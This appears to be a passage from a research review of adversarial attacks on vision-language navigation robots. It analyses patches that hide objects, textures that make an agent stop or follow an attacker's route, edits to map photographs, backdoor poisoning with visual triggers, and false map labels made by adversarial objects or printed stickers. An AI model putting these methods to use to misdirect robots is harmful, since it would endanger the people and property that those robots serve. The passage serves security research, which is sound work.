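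$$0.9835^{40}\approx0.51$$

The agent would then find the television in about 49% of episodes, even though each look has less than a 2% chance of success.

Small differences in the per-view rate have a large effect on this result. For the patch trained on 20 views but without trained opacity, the chance of 40 misses is $0.8926^{40}$, or about 1%. Training the opacity increases the share of views in which the television is hidden by only nine percentage points, but it raises the predicted share of failed episodes from 1% to 51%.

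The camouflage result fits this pattern. With a per-view miss rate of 85.12%, the chance of 40 misses in a row is about 0.2%. In the earlier version's television test, the camouflage hid the television in most views but only delayed the agent. It did not lower SR, and it reduced SPL only from 63.03% to 56.37%.

In practice, the looks are not independent, because the robot moves 25 centimetres or turns 30 degrees at a time and consecutive images are often very similar. If the 40 looks came in eight groups of five, and the detector gave the same result for every look in a group, the chance of missing the television in all 40 would be $0.9835^{8}$, or about 88%. This correlation helps the attacker because it gives the agent fewer independent chances to detect the television.

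The views in which the patch fails may also be close together. Lou and colleagues found this with camouflaged cars, where patterns from different methods failed at similar angles. If the patch fails only when the agent sees the television from the left, an agent that enters from the left will almost always find it, but one that enters from the right may never do so. The number of looks then matters less than the share of routes that pass through the area where the patch fails.

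The agent found the patched television in 60% of episodes, more often than the 49% predicted for 40 independent looks. Correlation between looks should have lowered the success rate below 49%. The agent may have had many more than 40 looks, or have seen the television from heights and distances that the test views didn't cover. The change of renderer may also have weakened the patch. Any object of the right category counts in ObjectNav, so a second, unpatched television would also have ended the search. With so few details about the episodes, the difference could also be chance. Recording the detector's output at every step would help separate these explanations.

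The map preserves even a single correct detection after the television leaves the camera's view, which helps the agent. But after a miss, the map directs the agent towards unexplored areas, so the agent gets fewer further looks at the television.

A longer search also gives the detector more chances to mistake something else for a television. In *Stubborn* (Luo, Yue and colleagues, 2022), false detections caused 47.7% of SemExp's failures, while failures to detect a visible goal caused only 2.7%. This makes sense for an agent that acts on one detection, because it can correct a miss by looking again, but a false detection can end the episode. False detections elsewhere may therefore have caused some of the failures with the patched television, although in Chen and colleagues' example the agent searched for 499 steps without detecting it.

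The same arithmetic helps an attacker who wants to create a false goal. A pattern that looks like a television in only 1.65% of views would fool such an agent in about 49% of episodes if the agent got 40 independent looks per episode.

### Agents that need more than one detection

Requiring more evidence can protect an agent from false detections, but it makes a real object easier to hide. If the agent in the earlier example needed two detections among its 40 looks instead of one, its chance of finding the patched television would fall from 49% to about 14%.

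Luo and colleagues built an agent called Stubborn that combines evidence from many frames. For each place on the map, it records how many times the camera has seen it, the total and highest confidence that the goal is there, and the highest confidence for any other category. The agent approaches a detection with confidence above 0.5. Once it is within a metre, a simple classifier uses the four numbers to accept or reject the object. If the classifier rejects it, the agent marks the place as a false detection and doesn't let it trigger another approach.

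Suppose this agent has seen a patched television in 30 frames, with a confidence of 0.9 in one and 0.05 in each of the others. The total is 2.35, compared with 24 for an ordinary television with an average confidence of 0.8. The classifier may reject the patched television because of this low total, despite the maximum of 0.9, and the agent would then ignore it. Stubborn skips this check after 200 steps because little time remains to search elsewhere, so the patch might work better early in an episode than late.

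Without an attack, the extra check raised Stubborn's SR on the official test set only from 22.2% to 23.7%, and the improvement on validation episodes was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues tested their patch only on PEANUT, so its effect on an agent like Stubborn is unknown.

An agent can also move deliberately to get better views. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, trained a system with two networks. One combines each new image with a running summary of the earlier ones and updates its answer, while the other chooses where the camera goes next. An earlier version chose each movement for what it would reveal immediately, and often returned to viewpoints it had already used. The newer version uses reinforcement learning to reduce its errors and uncertainty over several steps. It cut attack success rates by 95% across tasks that included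 classifying objects, recognising faces and detecting objects for self-driving cars.

In ObjectNav, unlike these tasks, the agent first has to find the object. Nothing prompts PEANUT to return to a patched television that its detector missed, because its map doesn't mark anything there as needing a second look. But a patch on a flat surface barely changes the depth readings, so an agent could keep a list of television-sized shapes that its detector can't classify and look at them again from other angles before leaving the room.

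## Making an instruction-following agent stop or take another route

Sending a robot to a place the attacker chooses is harder than making a detector miss a television, because the agent has to make several wrong decisions in the right order. In a 2025 paper at WACV, a computer-vision conference, Yang and colleagues tried to do this by repainting a single object. They also tried to make the agent stop beside the object, which is easier. On their main dataset, the textures stopped the agent in about three quarters of unseen episodes but brought it to the attacker's destination in only about a fifth.

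The agent was HAMT, which *History Aware Multimodal Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Chen, Guhur and colleagues, 2021) introduced for following written routes. At each step it receives the instruction, a panorama split into 36 images, and its record of earlier panoramas. It assigns a probability to stopping and to each neighbouring viewpoint, then takes the most probable option. On the Room-to-Room dataset (R2R), it succeeded in 76% of episodes in buildings it had trained in and 66% in unfamiliar ones.

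Yang and colleagues used R2R and Room-across-Room (RxR), which cover the same scanned buildings. RxR has longer routes, and its instructions average 78 words, compared with 29 in R2R.

### The attacker's route

Suppose a user tells the robot to walk past the sofa, turn into the hallway and stop at the bathroom door, but the attacker wants it to go to the back door. The attack viewpoint is a place on the user's route with a close view of the sofa. Yang and colleagues required the object to fill at least 40% of one of the 36 images there. The guide trajectory runs from the starting position to this viewpoint. The attacker's route runs from there to the back door and ends with the stop action.

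The attacker doesn't know which instruction the user will give or how the robot will reach the sofa, but does have HAMT's weights and a 3D scan of the building. For one training episode $i$, the loss is

$$\ell_i(x)=-\sum_{t=0}^{L+1}\ln\pi\big(\hat v_t\mid I_i,\;\tau_i,\;\hat v_{<t},\;o_{\le t}\big)$$

where

- $x$ is the sofa's texture;
- $\hat v_t$ is the choice the attacker wants at step $t$, the last one being to stop;
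- $I_i$ is the instruction and $\tau_i$ the guide trajectory;
- $\hat v_{<t}$ is the part of the attacker's route already covered;
- $o_{\le t}$ is the set of panoramas seen so far.

Researchers train instruction-following agents on correct routes with a cross-entropy loss. The attacker uses the same loss, but replaces the correct route with the attacker's chosen route and changes the texture to make the loss smaller.

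For example, if HAMT gives the attacker's three choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The probability of all three together is 0.36, which is $e^{-1.02}$. Raising the 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.18, while raising the 0.9 to 1 lowers it by only 0.11, so the attacker can reduce the loss most at the step with the lowest probability. The loss is stricter than necessary because HAMT always takes the most probable option, so a choice with a probability of 0.5 can already be enough.

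The stop attack uses the same calculation with an empty route, so the sum reduces to the probability of stopping at the attack viewpoint.

### Why one view of the sofa is not enough

Yang and colleagues rendered the repainted object at the attack viewpoint and at the next two viewpoints on the attacker's route. Neighbouring viewpoints in these buildings are about 2.1 metres apart on average (Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020, *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*), so the three views typically cover about four metres of walking.

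If the attacker renders the texture only from the attack viewpoint, then in the attacker's calculation it can influence later decisions only through HAMT's memory. HAMT condenses each past panorama into a single token by averaging the encodings of its 36 images and adding the image the agent was facing. A sofa that fills much of one or two images therefore contributes little to the token unless the agent was facing it. In the actual episode, the agent may still see the sofa two metres further on, from an angle at which the attacker never tested the texture.

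To measure the effect of this and other choices, Yang and colleagues repeated the route attack on about half of their R2R cases:

| Version of the attack | Ended at the attacker's destination | Cases out of 147 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard: 3 viewpoints, 3 instructions per route, budget 0.3, 300 rounds | 19.05% | 28 |
| 1 viewpoint | 4.08% | 6 |
| 2 viewpoints | 12.25% | 18 |
| 1 instruction per route | 12.93% | 19 |
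| 2 instructions per route | 17.69% | 26 |
| Budget 0.1 | 16.33% | 24 |
| Budget 0.5 | 22.45% | 33 |
| 600 rounds | 26.53% | 39 |
| 900 rounds | 26.53% | 39 |

The number of viewpoints mattered most. With only one viewpoint, the agent reached the attacker's destination about as often as it did without an attack in the full set of cases (3.66%). Most of the differences between budgets amount to only four or five cases and could be due to chance.

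Increasing the number of rounds from 600 to 900 brought no further arrivals. But Yang and colleagues used only 300 rounds for their main R2R results, so those results probably understate what the method can do with twice the computing time.

### One texture for many instructions

The texture has to work even when the user gives an instruction the attacker didn't anticipate. Yang and colleagues therefore computed each texture on recorded episodes that all passed through the attack viewpoint but had different instructions and different paths to it. They required at least five such episodes per attack and excluded any that reached the object by the same path as the test episode.

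Averaging over instructions works like averaging over camera positions. A pixel of the texture changes a lot only if the change helps the attack under most of the instructions, and such a change is more likely to help under a new instruction.

The training sets were small. In R2R, each attack used on average about six episodes to compute the texture and two more to choose its best version. Yang and colleagues then tested each texture on one episode that neither the attack nor HAMT had trained on.

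| Episodes | Stopped at the object, R2R | Stopped at the object, RxR | Ended at the attacker's destination, R2R | Ended at the attacker's destination, RxR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used to compute the texture | 98.28% | 46.05% | 30.26% | 25.26% |
| Used to choose the best version | 80.70% | 33.04% | 22.01% | 16.23% |
| Unseen | 75.98% | 25.20% | 21.61% | 20.47% |

In R2R, the stop attack was almost perfect on the episodes used to train it but about 22 percentage points less successful on unseen ones. Training it on more varied instructions might reduce this drop.

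Even when the attacker knew the exact instruction and the exact path to the object, the route attack made the agent end at the attacker's destination in only 30.26% of R2R episodes. Unfamiliar instructions lowered the success rate by another nine points, so most of the failures have other causes, probably including the number of decisions the attack has to influence. If the attack succeeded at each decision 76% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed at five in a row about 25% of the time.

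### The stop attack

HAMT stopped at the attack viewpoint in 2 of 204 unseen R2R episodes (0.98%) when the scenes were unaltered, and in 155 (75.98%) when the object was repainted. All of these stops were premature, because Yang and colleagues excluded episodes in which the user's route ended at that viewpoint.

Yang and colleagues suggest that such an object could create a no-go zone, where an agent stops regardless of its user's instructions. An earlier stop attack by Liu and colleagues usually repainted several objects instead of one.

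The attack had a much smaller effect in RxR, where the stop rate rose from 14.17% to 25.20%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to path length. RxR episodes average about 10.5 steps, compared with 6.1 in R2R, but the attack requires the agent to stop after only four to six. They think training on long routes gave HAMT a strong bias against stopping that early, which the texture has to overcome.

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers makes this explanation less convincing. In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) cut RxR episodes short so that the instruction ended where the agent stood. HAMT's average probability of stopping was then 0.65, or 0.72 when they added a sentence such as "This is your destination." If HAMT had learned not to stop early, these probabilities should have been lower on short paths, but they stayed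 fairly constant across path lengths.

HAMT also stopped at the attack viewpoint far more often in unaltered RxR scenes than in unaltered R2R scenes, which is the opposite of what a bias against early stopping would produce.

The instruction text may be a better explanation. When Yang, Majumdar and Lee shortened the path, they shortened the instruction too. In the stop attack, the full instruction remains, and in RxR it may describe five or six more steps in detail, so the texture has to outweigh all of that text. Yang and colleagues mention a similar second possibility, that the wider range of instructions and paths in RxR made the agent follow instructions more reliably. Cutting the instruction at the object while leaving the texture in place would help separate the two explanations.

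### Disruption and control

For the route attack, Yang and colleagues measured both how often the agent still reached the user's goal and how often it went to the attacker's destination, on 273 unseen cases in R2R and 254 in RxR:

| Outcome | R2R, unaltered | R2R, attacked | RxR, unaltered | RxR, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ended at the user's goal | 82.42% | 53.85% | 59.06% | 25.59% |
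| Ended at the attacker's destination | 3.66% | 21.61% | 5.51% | 20.47% |
| Came near the attacker's destination at any point | 11.36% | 38.46% | 35.43% | 78.74% |

In R2R, the attacked agent reached the user's destination in 78 fewer episodes and the attacker's in 49 more. In RxR, it reached the user's destination in 85 fewer episodes and the attacker's in 38 more. The attack was therefore better at disrupting the agent than at controlling it, especially in RxR, where at least 137 of the 254 attacked episodes ended at neither destination, compared with at least 90 without the attack.

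In attacked episodes, the agent's path was also slightly closer on average to the user's route than to the attacker's. In R2R, nDTW, which measures how closely a path follows a given route, averaged 53.68 out of 100 for the user's route and 46.65 for the attacker's. In RxR, the averages were 29.28 and 21.25. These comparisons are only rough because nDTW values for different reference routes aren't strictly comparable.

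In RxR, the agent came within three metres of the attacker's destination in 200 of 254 episodes but stopped there in only 52. Yang and colleagues again suggest path length as the reason, since the guide trajectory and the attacker's route together were two to three steps shorter than a typical RxR route. Coming near the destination may be enough in practice, for example if a thief is waiting at the back door. However, a lost agent wandering through the building will also come near many places by chance, which may account for part of the increase.

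The choice of the attacker's destination makes the arrival figures harder to interpret. It only had to be at least three metres from the user's goal, and the agent counts as having arrived anywhere within three metres. If the two places are four metres apart, an agent that stops halfway between them has reached both. The attacker's destination could also lie on the user's route, so an agent that merely stopped short of the user's goal would count as following the attacker. The agent came near the attacker's destination in 35.43% of unaltered RxR episodes, so many of these destinations were probably close to the route the user had described.

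These overlaps also affect the unaltered scenes, so they don't explain the whole increase from 10 to 59 arrivals in R2R, but they may make the attacker's control look greater than it is. A test with destinations in other rooms, well away from the user's route, would show how often the texture sends the agent somewhere it had no other reason to go.

### Would any strange pattern have done the same?

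Yang and colleagues compared each repainted object with the original. They report no comparison with a random pattern of the same strength, so some of the disruption may come simply from the object looking odd.

HAMT is easy to disrupt without a carefully computed pattern. In *AdvNav*, a plain black rectangle over part of every camera image made HAMT fail in 38.74% of the R2R episodes in which it otherwise succeeded. A search chose the rectangle's position, but its colour and size were fixed. The repainted objects reduced the number of successful R2R episodes by about 35%. A rectangle in every image is a much more persistent obstacle than one sofa, so these figures don't show that a randomly painted sofa would do equal harm, but they do make the missing test of one important.

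The stopping and arrival results are less open to this objection. A random pattern might confuse the agent, but it is unlikely to raise the number of stops at one place from 2 to 155, or to bring the agent six times as often to a destination the attacker chose in advance. A test with ordinary colour changes and rendering errors, like the one Chen and colleagues ran on robot arms in *Tex3D*, would strengthen the case.

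### Large objects and sofas

Yang and colleagues also examined which objects made the route attack work better. For each R2R case, they compared nDTW for the attacker's route before and after the attack. The 273 cases covered only 68 objects in 39 buildings, so their statistical model accounted for cases that shared an object.

Larger objects worked better. The nDTW for the attacker's route rose by 0.59 points for each additional percentage point of the image that the object filled at the attack viewpoint, so an object that fills 40% of that image would add about 18 points more than one that fills 10%. When Yang and colleagues averaged the object's size over all the views along the attacker's route, the effect was 1.50 points per percentage point.

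The larger effect for the whole route fits the experiment with one, two and three viewpoints. A sofa can influence several decisions if it stays in view, but mainly the first if the robot immediately leaves it behind. Size and position are hard to separate, though, because a route often leads towards an object that stays large along it. Yang and colleagues also warn against extending the straight line to much larger objects, since none filled more than 47% of a measured view.

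Of the six categories Yang and colleagues tested, sofas and tables were the easiest to exploit, adding 15.15 (p = 0.028) and 8.65 (p = 0.042) nDTW points. With six categories, one or two results this strong could arise by chance, but the test for any difference between categories gave clearer evidence (p = 0.002). The researchers suggest that sofas and tables are vulnerable at least partly because they are large. If so, other large furniture, such as a wardrobe, might work as well as a sofa.

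Textures also tended to work better when the training episodes approached the object from more varied directions, but the evidence for this was weaker.

Mentioning the repainted object in the user's instruction, as in "walk past the sofa", made no significant difference to the attack, because HAMT makes little use of object names. When Yang, Majumdar and Lee added "Walk towards the [object]" to an instruction, the probability that HAMT moved in roughly the right direction rose by only 0.069.

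The finding may not hold for newer agents. *GroundingVLN* (2026) presents an agent that links parts of the instruction to exact locations in the image before it moves. If such an agent looks for the sofa because the instruction mentions it, a new pattern on the sofa could affect the agent more than it affected HAMT.

### What the experiment made easier

Yang and colleagues moved HAMT along the correct guide trajectory to the attack viewpoint, then let it choose its own steps. This isolates the effect of the texture, because every episode includes a close view of the repainted object. But the results describe what happens after a robot has reached the object, and a real attacker would also need the robot to get there.

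An agent choosing its own route from the start might take a wrong turn before it sees the sofa, and such early mistakes are common enough to matter. In unaltered rendered scenes, HAMT succeeded in 82.42% of the R2R cases used for the attack, compared with 69.64% of episodes in the wider set they were drawn from. Forcing the start of the route probably explains part of the gap, since it rules out errors on the way to the object.

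The agent might also see the new texture from across the room and react too soon, which is another instance of the closed-loop problem. In the test, the altered texture appeared in every view that included the object, even during the guide trajectory. But when Yang and colleagues computed the texture, they rendered it only from the attack viewpoint onwards, so it was not designed for the distant views. The forced start prevented those views from changing the agent's path to the object.

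The fixed graph also helps the attacker, who can render exactly what the agent will see from each viewpoint. A real robot stops somewhere near a viewpoint instead. Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a model to suggest where a robot should go next, and only 29% of its suggestions were within half a metre of a neighbouring viewpoint on the graph, while 60% were within a metre.

If the sofa is two metres away, a sideways move of one metre changes the viewing angle by about 27 degrees. Yang and colleagues did not include such shifts when they computed the textures. Adding random camera positions would be a natural improvement, but it would require more rendering, and a texture that must work from more positions may be weaker at each.

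Current agents often don't use a navigation graph. The agent in *GroundingVLN* chooses a point in its camera image, and a planner turns that point into small movements. It succeeded in 69.9% of episodes in a version of R2R with free movement, and in 75.1% in the corresponding version of RxR. To redirect it, an attacker would have to shift the chosen point repeatedly as the agent moved, instead of changing a few choices between neighbouring viewpoints. The results for HAMT don't show whether one texture could do that.

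HAMT had trained in all the test buildings. Its success rate is about ten points lower in unfamiliar buildings, where it may be easier to mislead or may fail more often before the attack has any effect.

### Real robots and attackers without the weights

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't show whether the attack would succeed in a real building. They consider it possible because printed adversarial images have fooled image classifiers and instruction-following agents have worked on real robots. They conclude that developers should have adequate defences before deploying such agents.

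The robot study they cite only partly supports this. Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues put an agent trained in simulation on a wheeled robot in an office. The agent succeeded in 55.9% of episodes in a simulated copy of the office. On the robot, it succeeded in 46.8% when the researchers had mapped the office and drawn the navigation graph beforehand, and in 22.5% when they had not. A repainted sofa therefore seems most plausible as a threat in a building with a fixed map that the attacker can obtain.

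Some newer robots don't use such maps. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) describes one that follows instructions in unknown spaces without a map made in advance. An attacker then has no list of viewpoints to prepare a texture for, but could still scan the room and sample positions in it.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle, because an attacker needs only one texture, and each took 40 to 90 minutes to compute. Even with twice as many rounds, an R2R texture would take less than an hour and a half. Yang and colleagues call the computation substantial, and it was for them, because they computed more than 500 textures for the route attack alone.

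Access to HAMT's weights is a stronger assumption. Yang and colleagues expected a black-box version to be possible with more computation. *AdvNav* has since shown that an attacker can disrupt HAMT without gradients. Its search caused failure in 49.70% of the R2R episodes where the agent otherwise succeeded, after an average of 6.77 rounds of about 32 seconds each, or less than four minutes.

However, the attack in *AdvNav* is not a black-box version of the sofa attack. Its pattern covers every camera image, and the search fits the pattern to a single instruction. The search also uses the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions, which a person watching the robot could not see. It only tries to make the agent fail. Steering the agent to the back door by trial and error would be harder, because most random changes bring the agent no closer to the door and so give the search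 little information about what to try next.

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) criticises texture attacks for relying on the agent's weights and for using patterns that agents are very unlikely to meet in ordinary homes. The second criticism is fair if the purpose is to measure everyday reliability, but it has less force against a deliberate attack, since the attacker puts the pattern there. Such an attack depends on whether the people in the building would notice the sofa and remove it, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

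### Choosing the route through the map or the training data

Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024) controlled an agent's route without repainting anything. In *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, they attacked LM-Nav, an outdoor robot system that plans its whole route in advance. LM-Nav extracts landmarks from the instruction, compares them with photographs stored in a map, and searches for a path that passes the best matches.

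Islam and colleagues made nearly invisible changes to some of the stored photographs, so that those along the attacker's route matched the user's landmarks and competing ones matched them less well. LM-Nav then planned a route to the attacker's destination as if that route passed everything the user had mentioned. This is easier than choosing a sofa's texture, because the attacker can edit each photograph directly and no change of viewpoint will spoil the result. But the attacker needs write access to the robot's map, which a visitor or furniture seller wouldn't normally have.

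When Islam and colleagues added random noise, the system's internal description of an altered photograph changed much more than that of an ordinary one, so a robot's operator could use noise to check the map for altered photographs. This check might miss a texture that has to work from different angles and distances, because such a texture may be less sensitive to noise.

*Navigation as Attackers Wish* (2022) describes an attack during training. Several households train a shared agent without exchanging their data, and one of them contributes poisoned examples that teach the agent to ignore its instructions when it sees a visual trigger. According to the paper, a real object used as a trigger would have to look right from many viewpoints. Yang and colleagues solve this problem with a renderer, so an attacker could combine the two methods by training the agent to respond to a particular sofa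 and then placing that sofa in the building. The texture would not need to exploit an existing weakness in the agent, but the attacker would have to take part in its training.

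## Mislabelling objects in the maps of vision-language agents

Some agents build a map of a building and then look up objects in it by name. If an attacker alters a chair so that the agent records it as a table, the mistake stays in the map and can affect every later instruction that mentions a chair or a table. Xie and colleagues designed such an attack, Adversarial Object Fusion, in 2025. In simulated buildings it misled four agents while leaving their other tasks largely unaffected, but it was much weaker when the agent used a different vision-language model from the attacker's.

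### How the agent finds a chair

*Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation* (Huang, Mees and colleagues, 2023) introduced VLMaps, one of the four agents. A robot first drives through the building with a colour and depth camera. An image model called LSeg turns each pixel into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the pixel shows. LSeg's embeddings share a space with those of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, so a pixel on a chair gets an embedding close to CLIP's embedding of the word "chair".

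The software then works out where on the map each embedding belongs. The same team's *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation* (2025) gives the calculation for a pixel $u$:

$$P_k=D(u)\,K^{-1}\tilde u,\qquad P_W=T_{Wk}\,P_k$$

$$i=\mathrm{round}\big(\tfrac12 H+X/s\big),\qquad j=\mathrm{round}\big(\tfrac12 W-Z/s\big)$$

The depth reading $D(u)$ and the camera matrix $K$ turn the pixel, written $\tilde u$ with a 1 appended to its coordinates, into a point $P_k$ in front of the camera. The robot's estimate of its own position, $T_{Wk}$, then turns $P_k$ into a point $P_W = (X,Y,Z)$ in the building. The second line drops the height $Y$ and finds the point's cell $(i,j)$ in a top-down grid of $H$ by $W$ cells, each $s$ metres wide. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, each 5 centimetres wide, a point at $X=2$ and $Z=3$ metres lands in cell (540, 440).

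To find a chair, the software takes a list of words such as "chair", "table" and "sofa", measures the cosine similarity between each word's embedding and each cell's, and labels each cell with the closest word. A cell with similarities of 0.30 to "chair", 0.26 to "table" and 0.21 to "sofa" is labelled "chair". To change that label, an attacker only has to reverse the 0.04 gap between "chair" and "table".

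Pixels from many frames usually land in the same map cell. If the cell stores their average, the attack doesn't have to work in every frame. Suppose "chair" leads by 0.04 in the views where the attack fails and "table" leads by 0.10 where it works. The cell is then labelled "table" once the attack works for about 29% of its pixels. This tolerance for failed frames doesn't extend to attacks on PEANUT, the television-seeking agent, because a single correct detection can end its search.

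In VLMaps, a language model, originally GPT-3, translates the user's instruction into code, such as a command to move to the chair, and the robot drives to the matching cells in the map. If the chair in the living room is mislabelled as a table, the robot may go to a chair in the bedroom instead, and nothing in the map indicates a mistake. If the user asks for the table, the robot may go to the mislabelled chair. VLMaps also accepts goals such as "in between the sofa and TV", so one wrong label can move a goal defined by two objects.

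Robots can share a VLMap, so a labelling error would spread to every robot that uses the map. Robots also use the map's labels to decide which objects are obstacles. For example, a wheeled robot has to avoid a sofa, while a drone can ignore it. An attack that made a sofa look like a rug might remove it from the wheeled robot's list of obstacles, though Xie and colleagues do not report testing this.

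The result also depends on the word list. An attack that makes a chair look like a fire extinguisher may not work as intended if "fire extinguisher" isn't on the list. An agent could instead accept only matches above a fixed similarity threshold, but *Do Visual Language Grid Maps Capture Latent Semantics?*, which evaluated VLMaps without any attack, concludes that choosing such thresholds is an open problem.

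### From a chair to an adversarial chair

The attacker starts with colour and depth images of the building. LLaVA selects the images that contain a chair, a detector called Grounding DINO draws a box around the chair, and a segmentation model called SAM outlines its pixels. The attacker projects the outlined pixels into 3D and groups nearby points with DBSCAN, a clustering method. In a room with four chairs, outlines from dozens of images should form four clusters, and the attacker picks one at random. When Xie and colleagues used SAM's outlines directly, without clustering, the positions were disordered and didn't show where the object was.

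The attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the points of the chosen chair, $O$, to produce the altered chair $O'=O+\delta$. To draw the chair from a particular view, the software moves the points into the camera's coordinates and divides by their depth. This formula is much simpler than the mesh renderers in the other attacks, and it includes no lighting and no check for whether one point hides another.

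The attacker then looks for the perturbation that minimises

$$\mathcal L_{3D}(O',O)+\mathbb E_{v}\big[w_v\,\mathcal L_{2D}(v)\big],\qquad \mathcal L_{3D}=\|O'-O\|^2+L_{\mathrm{CD}}(O',O)$$

Like the other attacks, this one averages over views $v$, here with a weight $w_v$ for each. The 3D loss keeps the altered chair similar to the original, with the squared difference for colour and the Chamfer distance $L_{\mathrm{CD}}$ for shape. The 2D loss makes the chair look like a table to the model:

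$$\mathcal L_{2D}=-\cos\big(m(O'_v),m(I^t)\big)-\alpha\cos\big(m(O'_v),T^t\big)-\beta\cos\big(b(O'_v),b(O_v)\big)$$

where

- $m(O'_v)$ is the model's features inside the chair's outline in view $v$;
- $m(I^t)$ is the features inside the outline of a table in a reference picture;
- $T^t$ is the embedding of the word "table";
- $b(\cdot)$ is the features outside the chair's outline, before and after the change;
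- $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.01$ set the weights.

If the attacker only wants to hide the chair, the first two terms change sign and compare the altered chair with the original chair and the word "chair".

The last term is included because the encoder processes the whole image, so altering a chair can also change the features of the wall behind it. Its weight is very small. Raising the similarity to the word "table" from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.2, while a drop in background similarity from 1 to 0.8 raises it by only 0.002. The term therefore has little effect except when different changes help the attack about equally.

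The masked terms don't work as printed. Xie and colleagues multiply the features by the mask, which sets everything outside the object to zero, and flatten the result into a list. If the chair is on the left of one image and the table is on the right of the other, no position is non-zero in both lists, so their similarity is zero whatever the chair looks like. The flattened list is also far longer than a word's embedding, so the two can't be compared. The program probably averages the features inside each outline first, which would solve both problems.

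### Combining the views

The weight of a view depends on how confident the segmentation is and how large the object appears:

$$w_v=\frac{q_v}{\sum_{v'}q_{v'}},\qquad q_v=\mathrm{score}_v+\frac{N_v}{N}$$

$N_v$ is the number of pixels the object covers in view $v$, and $N$ is presumably the total over all views. If a close view has a score of 0.9 and 80% of the pixels, and a distant view has a score of 0.5 and 20%, their weights are 0.71 and 0.29.

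Lou and colleagues instead gave more weight to difficult views for their car camouflage. That would probably work better against an agent that decides from the doorway. Favouring close views makes sense against a map that averages pixels, because those views contribute more pixels to each cell.

Optimising for one view can undo progress on another, so the attack checks each update against the previous view before accepting it. If the mean squared change in that view's perturbation is 0.01 or more, the attack rejects the update, lowers the current view's weight and tries again. If the previous view's loss changes by 0.05 or more, the attack discards the update and tightens the limit on the perturbation. After a set number of failures, it skips the view.

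These checks are fairly loose. A mean squared change of 0.01 corresponds to a typical change of 0.1 per value, which is most of the perturbation budget of 32/255 (about 0.125). The checks consider only the previous view, so small reductions in the attack's strength in earlier views could accumulate over a long sequence. The second check uses the absolute change in loss, so it also rejects updates that make the attack much stronger in the previous view.

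### Tests on four agents

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on VLMaps and three other agents. CoW (CLIP on Wheels) searches for an object that the user names, without training for that task. CLIP-Fields stores CLIP-based descriptions of a scene in a neural network. ORION talks with its user to find personal belongings. The buildings came from the Matterport3D and HM3D datasets. The researchers chose 20 scenes, 10 objects per scene and 10 instructions per object, which gave 2,000 instructions for each agent and dataset.

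They compared the attack with two attacks on images and two on 3D objects. In one example, the model originally recognised a chair with a confidence of 0.44:

| Attack | What it changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MF | The whole image | Confidence in "chair" fell to 0.41, and tasks without an altered object suffered too |
| AdvCLIP | A separate patch in each image | Confidence in "chair" fell to 0.13, but the patches failed from new viewpoints |
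| Liu and colleagues' spatiotemporal attack | The 3D object | Worked on routes like those used to compute it, poorly on others |
| TT3D | The 3D object | Stronger than the spatiotemporal attack, but less reliable than Xie and colleagues' attack |
| Adversarial Object Fusion | The 3D object | The model labelled the chair a table with a confidence of 0.81 |

Adversarial Object Fusion disrupted navigation more than the baselines when the task involved an altered object, and it did little harm to other tasks. Both 3D baselines also affected how the agents perceived things near the altered object. To check that perception was the cause, Xie and colleagues showed the models 20 images of each object from new viewpoints. Their attack still worked in most of these images, while the image attacks failed. The attack success rate in this test measures misled predictions rather than failed episodes.

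None of the four baselines was designed to make a vision-language model mislabel a 3D object in a map, so beating them is weak evidence that the attack is strong. Comparing the attack with a simpler version of itself would reveal more. When Xie and colleagues removed parts one at a time, they found that the 2D loss was crucial and that fusing views made the optimisation more stable. The 3D loss mainly kept the object looking like the original.

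When an instruction listed several goals in sequence, altering the first object did more harm than altering the last. The robot ended up in a different part of the building, which also harmed its search for the later objects, whereas altering the last object affected only that goal.

Xie and colleagues replaced the object's colour and depth values in the images and then rebuilt the map, rather than rendering the altered object in the simulator. The attack therefore didn't have to survive a change of renderer, which had weakened Liu and colleagues' textures. They also distorted the altered objects with shearing, scaling, noise and changes in brightness. The attack remained effective, though shearing and noise weakened it most. Xie and colleagues mention painting and 3D printing as ways to make such an object but didn't make one.

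### Does the attacker need the agent's own model?

Agents that use the same kind of model can have different image encoders. Xie and colleagues computed objects with one encoder and tested them with another, switching between a vision transformer and a ResNet in LSeg and between two sizes of transformer in CLIP. The attack lost at most 25.0% of its effect. This may be because each switch kept the same kind of model and probably the same text embeddings for words such as "table".

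The attack's effectiveness fell by at most 7.9% on another dataset that contained the same objects. Xie and colleagues point out that changing datasets this way amounts to seeing the objects from other viewpoints, so the result supports their claim about new viewpoints but doesn't show that the attack works on a different chair.

When the agent used a different vision-language model altogether, the effect fell significantly, to about that of the best baseline that had full access to the target model. An attacker who doesn't know which model a robot uses could still cause some errors, but couldn't reliably make a particular chair look like a table.

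### A printed word can put a false label in the map

An attacker may not need to optimise anything. CLIP learned from captioned images that often contain text, and it tends to label an object with whatever is written on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested a robot that had to find an object in a simulated home, pick it up and carry it somewhere. They put stickers in the homes printed with the name of that object.

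The robot's map divides space into 5-centimetre cubes and stores a label for each. The map records a detected object as the goal if CLIP gives it a similarity of at least 0.28 to the goal's name. Ordinary objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and real goals between 0.28 and 0.30. A sticker with the word "cup" scores about as high as a cup, so a threshold high enough to exclude the sticker would exclude cups too.

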